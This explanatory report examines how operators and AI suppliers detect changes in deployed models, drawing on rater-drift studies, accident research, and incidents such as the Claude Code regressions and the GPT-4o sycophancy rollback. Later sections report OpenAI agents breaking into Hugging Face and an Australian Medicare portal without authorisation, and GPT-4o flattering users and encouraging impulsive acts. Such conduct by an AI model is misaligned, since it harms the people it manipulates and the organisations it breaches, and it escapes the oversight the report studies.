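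Human experts also change their minds without explaining why, but Hatherley rejects the charge that he holds AI to a double standard. He argues that people can answer questions about their reasons, that small changes in what they know rarely change their advice dramatically, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model. He grants that unexplained changes by people also cause problems. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which confused doctors and damaged their trust. His first argument is weaker for language models, which also answer questions about their reasons, although their answers may not describe how they reached the output.

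Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, broaden the idea to mean a failure to give users access to important changes in a form they can use. On this view, even a perfectly documented update can be opaque if the document is too technical or the user has no time to read it. This definition is more relevant to operators, but it is less about the opacity of models and more about poor communication.

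The paper's main example, again hypothetical, is a system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months of use, the supplier retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have new software. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update stays within the limits that the supplier set out in its original safety assessment, so EU law would not require a new one. But the system now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and changes its recommendation more often in borderline cases. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about these changes keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. It might have been enough for the doctor to know that the system's advice on elderly patients had changed, without knowing how retraining had altered the model.

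## Does the operator's own standard drift when the system stays the same?

In the largest study of this question, people judging unchanged language models became steadily harder to please over 15 months. If the engineer's standards rise in the same way, she may report that her agent has got worse when it hasn't changed. People can also come to accept faults they would once have reported, but the best evidence for that comes from accident investigations outside AI.

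### Harsher verdicts on the same models

A person who complains that a model has got worse is comparing what they received with what they expected. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) investigates whether changing expectations could explain such complaints. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or choose "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

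The researchers kept only votes on pairs in which both models were fixed. Each was either a dated version that its supplier publishes as unchanging or a model whose weights are public and fixed. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so this trend comes from many short, overlapping records. But 14 pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

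Across all the models on the site, including new ones, the share rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. People rejected answers about as often as before, even though the answers had become much better. By the researchers' ratings, a typical model from the last month would score about 78% against one from the first, counting a tie as half a win.

### Why rankings can stay steady

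Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short:

"both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r

Raising the threshold r makes voters reject both answers more often, but it doesn't affect which answer is better. Suppose the stronger model writes the better answer two-thirds of the time, and there are no ties. In 100 comparisons, voters at first reject both answers 10 times, and the stronger model wins the other 90 by 60 to 30. If the threshold rises and voters reject 12 more pairs, 8 of which the stronger model would have won, it wins the remaining 78 by 52 to 26, which is still two-thirds.

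The split would change if the newly rejected pairs were unusual. If the stronger model would have won all 12 of them, for example, its share would fall to 62%. However, one common derivation of the kind of ratings the researchers used assumes that random variation in quality follows a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell curve. Under that assumption, the split stays exactly the same however high the threshold rises.

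In the real votes, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share should have moved towards a half. That share had earlier fallen by as much as 9 points during the first months, when there were few votes, and recovered only partly.

A steady ranking doesn't prove that the threshold rose, though. In the equation, lowering the quality of both answers by one point has the same effect as raising r by one point. If people had started asking harder questions, both models might have given worse answers, and voters with unchanged standards would have rejected more of them.

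### Did the voters change?

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in ways that should have reduced or removed the trend if something other than the voters had caused it.

| Votes analysed | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same, adjusted for the request's language, subject and difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Easy English requests with a single answer from each model | 1.30 |
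| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Adjusted for every recorded change to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A change in who was voting can't easily explain these results, because individual voters became harsher over time. Later newcomers also started out harsher than earlier ones. They had no previous recorded votes on the site, so they seem to have brought higher standards with them.

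This fits *adaptation-level theory*, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to the theory, people judge each thing against a reference level formed by their experience of similar things. As those things improve, the reference level rises and an unchanged thing seems worse. The engineer might find her agent clumsy after using a better one at home, even if hers still works exactly as it did in spring.

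If a person's reference level is built from long experience, one impressive answer should barely move it. The votes are also consistent with this, since people were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. But the researchers didn't know which other AI systems each voter had used, so they couldn't test directly whether better models had raised people's standards.

The study's weakest point is that its voting records contain no request text, only tags and other basic information. These explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so an increase in difficulty could easily go unrecorded. The researchers estimated how much hidden differences in the requests would matter if they were related to time in the same way as the recorded ones. The trend would fall to 0.98 points a month if recorded and hidden differences together explained 10% of the variation in votes, and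 to zero if they explained 23%. Harder requests could therefore account for part of the rise, even among votes by the same person.

The study has other limits. The records identify voters by network address, so several people in one office could look like a single voter. The voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and probably few of them were supervising a system at work. The paper is a preprint. Its data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since then.

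If the voters did change, they may have started rejecting answers they once considered good enough, or they may have read more closely and found real flaws they used to miss. For an operator, a higher standard of acceptable work means a lower criterion, while closer reading could increase sensitivity. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues suggest testing people with answers whose flaws are already known.

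### Correcting for a moving standard

If standards rise for all models together, votes on some unchanged models can show how much to correct the votes on others. The researchers tested this on 18 models that had each received at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they measured the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted those changes from the votes on its own pairs. If these votes rose by 7 points on one model's pairs and by 6 points on the other pairs over the same months, a rise of 1 point would remain.

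Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and only three models still showed a significant rise. Without it, a supplier could easily have looked for a fault in a model that had not changed.

The correction does not show why the votes became harsher. If people asked all the models harder questions, it would remove that effect too. It is therefore useful for checking whether one model has changed, which doesn't require knowing the cause of the shared drift. But users may need more from a model than they did a year ago, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting people's current satisfaction alongside the corrected figure.

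One operator makes too few judgements to copy this method exactly. If the engineer rated 50 new answers a month from an unchanged model, the share she rejected would vary by chance by about 5 percentage points, three times the average monthly drift on Chatbot Arena. She would do better to rate the same saved answers again, using a fixed reference set of the kind covered in a later section.

The study also doesn't show that complaints about a model are usually wrong. Some have led people to discover real faults, as the next section describes.

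### Learning to accept a fault

An operator's standard can also fall. In one form of this, people see a departure from the rules, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to treat it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* applies the term to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same process before both shuttle disasters. Hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets before Challenger was lost, and foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle before Columbia was lost. The original design allowed for neither problem. After the first incidents, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, then took further incidents as evidence that it was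 behaving as predicted. The Board compares NASA's idea of normal experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster rocket. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than similar earlier ones, and later postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's next flight, during which the shuttle was destroyed.

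The engineers inspected and analysed the damage, but they considered each incident separately, and several trouble-free flights often followed. This differs from automation complacency, in which people stop looking. Telling the engineers to pay closer attention might not have helped, because they already knew about the damage and had decided it was acceptable.

The engineer with the coding agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent begins to skip tests on small changes, and each skip has a one-in-fifty chance of letting through a serious fault. She would see ten harmless skips in a row about 82% of the time. If she then accepted skipped tests as normal, she would be treating good luck as evidence that skipping them is safe.

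Relaxing a standard isn't always a mistake. If the agent skips tests only when it edits comments, the operator may be right to stop objecting. Accident investigators start from cases that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often people tolerate something odd that is harmless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed tight budgets and schedules, so a change in what people considered normal doesn't fully explain the decisions at NASA.

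### Slow changes

A standard can also move because the system changes so slowly that the operator keeps adjusting to it. Suppose the agent's average edit grows by 10% a month, and the engineer objects only when the average is more than 15% larger than the month before. She would never object, even though the edits would be about three times as large after a year. Comparing the latest edits with those from the first month would make the change obvious.

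Vision research offers some evidence that people miss slow changes. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* describes videos in which one part of the scene changes slowly and others change quickly, and treats the quick changes as easier to detect. But viewers watch such videos briefly, whereas an operator has to remember how a system behaved months ago.

The findings of a well-known paper that seemed more relevant are now in doubt. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, reported four laboratory studies in which people had to catch others cheating. They were less likely to object when the behaviour got worse gradually than when it changed suddenly. A later direct replication of one of the studies, in which Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original result. In a 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website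 about the data behind Gino's papers, Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports interviews with clinicians who used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment. In routine cases, even sceptical staff thought it reasonable to trust the tool and work faster. Several physicians said they relied less on their own instincts when reviewing its plans, and one said, "my instincts feel duller". The paper calls this "vigilance drift". Early figures showed faster planning and slightly better plans, so the tool's performance gave no sign of a problem. But the interviews can't show whether the clinicians missed more errors.

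*CRiDiT* (2026) used a test system to track whether people's trust in an AI matched its performance. In 16 of 25 cases where the AI got worse, the human-side measure did not change, for both experts and non-experts. People may have missed the decline, or noticed it and considered it unimportant. Neither would necessarily mean that their standards had fallen.

### When anomalies become rare

Operators who see fewer serious anomalies may start to count milder ones. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this idea in seven studies, at least six of them with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue end stayed at 50% for one group and fell from 50% to 6% for the other. Students in the second group began to call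 dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

The researchers call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. It occurred even when they told students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to stay consistent or offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue. The effect also appeared in more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people called more of the neutral faces threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

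If this happened to an operator, a real improvement in the system could go unnoticed. Take the operator from the first section, with a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion of 0.4. Suppose a supplier's fix reduces anomalies from 100 in every 1,000 sessions to 10, and her criterion then falls to zero:

| | Real anomalies caught | False alarms | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 80 | 45 | 125 |
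| After the fix, same criterion | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
| After the fix, criterion of zero | 9 | about 106 | about 115 |

Anomalies have fallen by 90%, but her alarms have fallen by only 8%. Someone who looked only at the total number of alarms could conclude that the fix had barely worked.

The Chatbot Arena votes may partly reflect the same effect. As models improved, bad answers should have become rarer, and voters may have responded by broadening what they counted as bad. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from a rise in the general standard people expected.

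This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets as they become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the shift depended on whether people were told if their answers were right. They analysed the judgements of 51 online workers, who each did the dot task both with and without feedback. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue end fell from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people became less likely to call a given dot blue if they had feedback, and more likely if they didn't. Feedback changed the direction in which their criterion for blue moved, while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

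Lyu and colleagues suggest an explanation. People without feedback may notice that they keep answering "no", suspect they have become too strict, and start answering "yes" more often. Because there are now many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss, people with feedback see that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about answering "yes".

A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category afterwards. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) also found that when targets became rarer in a visual search task, misses increased with feedback and false alarms increased without it. However, Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners in which neither effect appeared without feedback, so trained people may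 not widen their categories as readily as students do.

An operator's feedback is usually lopsided. The engineer soon learns whether an alarm was false when she investigates it, but she may not find out for weeks that she accepted faulty code. She therefore hears about more of her false alarms than her misses, which would probably make her too reluctant to raise an alarm. A professional monitor who flags suspicious sessions for another team and never hears what happened may instead become too quick to flag them. These are only predictions, because Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown.

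### False alarms and misses

The forms of drift lead to different errors, and only some have been studied with AI systems:

| How the operator's standard changes | Likely error | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expects more as other models improve | False alarms, including reports of updates that never happened | Over a million votes by members of the public, but none by people supervising a system |
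| Counts milder oddities as serious ones become rare | False alarms | No direct test |
| Wants stronger evidence after many false alarms | Misses | No direct test |
| Accepts a repeated fault because nothing bad has followed | Misses | Clinicians' accounts of relying on a tool more, with no count of missed faults |
| Adjusts to a slow decline | Misses | Trust often stayed the same as a system got worse, for reasons that remain unclear |

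An operator could become stricter about one kind of behaviour and more lenient about another. After a year, the engineer might reject clumsy code she used to accept, but no longer object when the agent skips its tests. The total number of changes she rejects could stay the same, so she would have to track the two kinds of decisions separately to notice either change.

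## How were real changes and incidents in deployed systems noticed?

For most of the faults that AI companies have described in detail, users complained before the company's own tests found anything. The companies then took between a few days and about a month to fix these faults. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, the agents' developer found out only afterwards, in one case about eight weeks later.

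| Case | Began | First sign | Fixed, or traced to the developer's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | Some testers' unease before release | Rollback began 28 April 2025 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | User complaints | Fix began 4 September 2025 |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | User complaints | 2 September 2025 |
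| Claude: errors in choosing the next word | 25–26 August 2025 | User complaints | 4–12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | User complaints | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | User complaints | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic's wider tests | 20 April 2026 |
| Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI's review of old activity | By 12 August 2026 |
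| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July | 20 July 2026 |

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the software around the model, while the model itself stayed the same.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long for a reply that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks.

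Anthropic announced this change in a dialog box inside the program, but some people missed it. When Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, discussed the complaints on Hacker News as bcherny, one user replied that they hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the agent's work "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day as a result. Soon after the change, users began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. The company restored the old default on 7 April.

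The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent gradually lost the record of its reasons, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Because the bug began only after a long break, an engineer could have had a normal agent in the morning and a forgetful one after lunch.

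Third, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

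The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

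The bug that discarded reasoning got through reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An experiment running only inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its employees were using a slightly different system from the one customers had, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers were seeing.

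Anthropic's early responses made matters worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny said Anthropic had lowered the default effort because users had complained about high token use (tokens are the units of text that count towards a user's limit). Two days later, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company denied making the change because of a shortage of computing power. By then, Anthropic had fixed the bug that discarded reasoning. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

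If a supplier wrongly denies that the system has changed, a careful operator may waste time looking for the cause in the work or their own standards. One engineer told his followers that such denials "make you start questioning the quality of your own work".

### One user's records, and the dispute over them

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, whom PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies as the author of a long post on the code-sharing site GitHub. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* summarises her analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single agent actions, such as reading a file). She concluded that Claude Code had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing it straight away.

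*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report posted by benvanik (2026), has the same totals and gives the details. Claude itself wrote it from the user's logs.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
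| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Few people would remember how many files an agent used to read before each edit, but the logs recorded it in both the good period and the bad one. They are therefore better evidence of a change in behaviour than anyone's impression that the agent had become lazy.

They are weaker evidence of what caused the change. The report blamed an update that hid the model's reasoning from users, which Anthropic rolled out between 5 and 12 March, just as the complaints grew. Cherny replied that the update affected only the display. He added that logs on a user's computer would no longer contain the hidden reasoning, and that this had probably skewed the analysis.

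Cherny's reply only partly answers the report, which had estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a code attached to each block. In blocks where both were available, the two lengths tracked each other closely. By this estimate, the typical amount of reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February, when users could still see all of it. Cherny acknowledged that two other changes could have reduced the amount of reasoning. One was the new default in early March. The other came on 9 February with Opus 4.6, a new model that varied how long it reasoned instead of working to a fixed budget.

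The dates suggest that the new model contributed to the change in the logs. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes that Anthropic later described. InfoQ writes that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with those three changes, but none of them can explain a fall that happened before they were made. The logs may therefore combine the new model's ordinary habits with the faults that followed. Anthropic might reasonably not call those habits a fault, but they would still have made this user's baseline out of date.

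The user's work had also changed. In February, they ran one to three agents at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, they ran from five to more than ten at a time, across ten projects. Most of their January logs were lost, so the "good" period covers only two weeks and, judging by the report's percentages, about 1,200 edits, compared with over 14,000 in each later period. The ratio had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, before any known change.

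The user wrote a script with a list of phrases to detect when the agent tried to stop early or disown a problem. It was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This is one of the report's most striking figures, but probably its weakest. The user had added each phrase to the list after seeing the agent use it, so the count of zero for the earlier period is poor evidence of how the agent behaved then.

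Anthropic learned more from individual conversations. A different user sent Cherny the reference numbers of five sessions, and Cherny compared the transcripts with Anthropic's records. The effort setting had been high throughout. The agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that varies how long the model reasons and suggested turning it off. The user did, and reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's later account does not list this feature among its three causes, so at least one lead was still unexplained when the dispute ended.

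Outside tests didn't settle the matter either. Techzine reports that some published benchmark results seemed to show a decline. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier and later scores came from different sets of tasks and differed only slightly on the tasks they shared. Nolan cites a security company's claim that it had measured a 47% drop in code quality, and another company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older models. The differences in the second company's results are tiny, and they are between different models rather than within one model before and after a change.

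Willison, an independent developer, concludes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". That is right about the complaints as a whole, but it does not show that each user had noticed one of the three faults. Laurenzo's case shows that someone can document a real change in detail without being able to tell which of several updates caused it.

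### When a fault affects a small share of requests

Suppose users normally complain about 2% of their sessions. A fault then doubles the complaint rate to 4%, but only in a tenth of the traffic. The rate across all sessions becomes:

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 4%) = 2.2%

In 20,000 sessions, the supplier would receive about 440 complaints instead of 400, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 20 in either direction. If the supplier knew which tenth to look at, 200 sessions would be just as informative, because complaints there would rise from 4 to 8 and chance typically moves that number by 2. Real complaints also rise and fall with news coverage and price changes, which makes a small rise in the total even harder to detect.

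Anthropic had this problem in 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models. The first, on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs and affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. With the invented rates above, doubling the complaint rate for those requests would raise the overall rate from 2% to 2.016%.

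Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests between servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

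The fault also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. One user could therefore get a run of poor answers while a colleague got none, so their reports looked contradictory to Anthropic even though both were accurate.

Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which even a new user could recognise as abnormal. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. That would be much harder to recognise, because a language model's choice of words varies anyway. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

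Anthropic rolled back the change that caused the character fault on 2 September. It rolled back the change that caused the word-selection fault for one model on 4 September. It then noticed user reports about another model that fitted the same cause, and rolled back the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

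Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, had engineers check some outputs by hand and tried the change on a small group of users. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. Its evaluations were noisy, and the model often recovered from an isolated mistake, so a test of only the final result could miss the fault. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers, because the change was so routine.

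Tracing a rise in complaints to a particular change can be harder than it seems, because a supplier may make many changes in a week and the complaints don't show which one is responsible. Anthropic knew when complaints had risen and had a record of its own changes, which is more than any customer had, and it still took several days to connect the two.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off

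In April 2025, testers who assessed a model's behaviour had doubts about an update before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it anyway.

The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the part of the model's training that had kept sycophancy in check.

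Before releasing a new version, OpenAI ran automated tests on it, had experienced model designers talk to it at length, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old one. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the designers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, so the designers had no test results to support their unease.

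OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The comparison with users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users rate agreement highly, a model trained on their ratings will tend to agree with them and so score well.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

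This was much faster than the repairs to Claude, probably because the update reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT within two days, leaving no large group of unaffected users to dilute the complaints. It probably also helped that OpenAI knew which update to suspect and still had the old version to go back to, whereas Anthropic had to find its faults among many routine changes.

The testers are among the few people in these cases who resemble trained monitors. They knew the earlier versions well and noticed a change that the measurements had missed. But we can't estimate their sensitivity from one correct warning, however serious the consequences of ignoring it, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem, and the company's decision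 was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release because of such impressions, even when the figures look good. In signal detection terms, this lowers its criterion for stopping a release, which should catch more bad updates but also delay more good ones. OpenAI could check whether the trade-off is worthwhile by recording every tester's verdict before each release and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

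### Agents that acted without permission

In the cases above, a user had a reason to complain. In two incidents in 2026, agents acted without authorisation during OpenAI's internal work, where no customer was watching them.

The first incident to come to light was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

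The other break-in happened earlier, but OpenAI found it later. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, from documents that the Australian government released in November:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
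|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness in its system | 88 |

OpenAI found its agent's activity in a Medicare portal while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It had received no warning from Medicare's systems or from anyone watching the agent. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been looking for misaligned activity by its models, meaning actions it had not intended. Without the July incident, OpenAI might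 have found the June one much later or not at all.

The agency also failed to notice the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had not detected it. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and nothing suggests that the website stopped working, so the public had little to notice. The agent's task was to research medical spending, so someone who saw only its final answer could have assumed the figures came from an ordinary search.

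The size of the review explains part of the delay. Information Age quotes OpenAI as saying the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose a supplier has a billion runs to search and 100 of them contain a break-in. If its software flags all 100 but also wrongly flags one normal run in 10,000, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and people would still have to work out which ones.

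However, this can't explain the further 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. OpenAI attributed this delay to checking the facts, and has since said that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that the agency checked once a day. Other parts of the government, including the prime minister's office, learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

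### User complaints as an alarm

User complaints revealed the Claude faults because users did things that the tests did not cover. They ran the public version of the product, left sessions idle over lunch and worked on large projects, and there were far more of them than any team of testers. After the first episode, in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it needed a continuous signal from users as well as its own tests. After the second, in 2026, it credited the people who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

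But the false-alarm rate of public complaints is unknown. People also complain about models that have not changed, partly because their standards rise, as votes on Chatbot Arena suggest. In early March, Anthropic's staff could not tell whether they were seeing the effect of a fault or an ordinary bad week. Dismissing the complaints, which looked like caution about false alarms, delayed the search for real faults.

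A complaint is more useful when the supplier can connect it to a record. An engineer who is told only that "Claude has got worse" doesn't know what to investigate. With a reference number, the supplier can look up the date, the software version, the effort setting and what the agent did on each turn, then compare complaints within groups that share these details instead of across all users. A supplier could find the affected tenth of its traffic in the example above this way. The user has to agree to share the conversation, which some people with confidential work can't do.

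Noticing a problem also depends on somebody looking at the output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said that people working with an agent can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in automated pipelines such drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The claim about people is too optimistic, since those who check an agent's code often miss silent defects. The claim about pipelines seems right, because nobody sees the agent's work when one program passes it straight to another, and the first complaint may be about a problem several steps after the fault.

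These cases share a selection problem, because a change that nobody notices leaves no case to study. Suppose a supplier introduces 20 faults in a year, users notice five, and the supplier investigates and publicly describes only those five. Every published account would begin with a user's complaint, and a reader might conclude that users are good at noticing faults, although they missed three-quarters of them. Nearly all of the detail here also comes from two companies that published it by choice or under public pressure. A supplier with no such accounts may have had fewer faults, found fewer, or not disclosed them.

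The delays in the table at the start of this section are biased in the same way. They range from four days to about eight weeks, but the table covers only faults and incidents that somebody has found. A fault or incident that began in 2025 and is still undiscovered would lengthen the average if it could be included.

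## Which training keeps operators able to spot abnormal behaviour?

Letting people experience an automated system's failures during training has the best experimental support, but those experiments used students supervising a simulated spacecraft. Airports plant fake threats in baggage images to keep screeners alert, and airlines retrain pilots when an aircraft changes. Computer scientists have taught people where a particular AI model makes mistakes. Researchers seem to have tested only this last method in controlled experiments with AI models, and those models are now several years old.

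### Experiencing failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared two ways of training 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they also had two smaller tasks.

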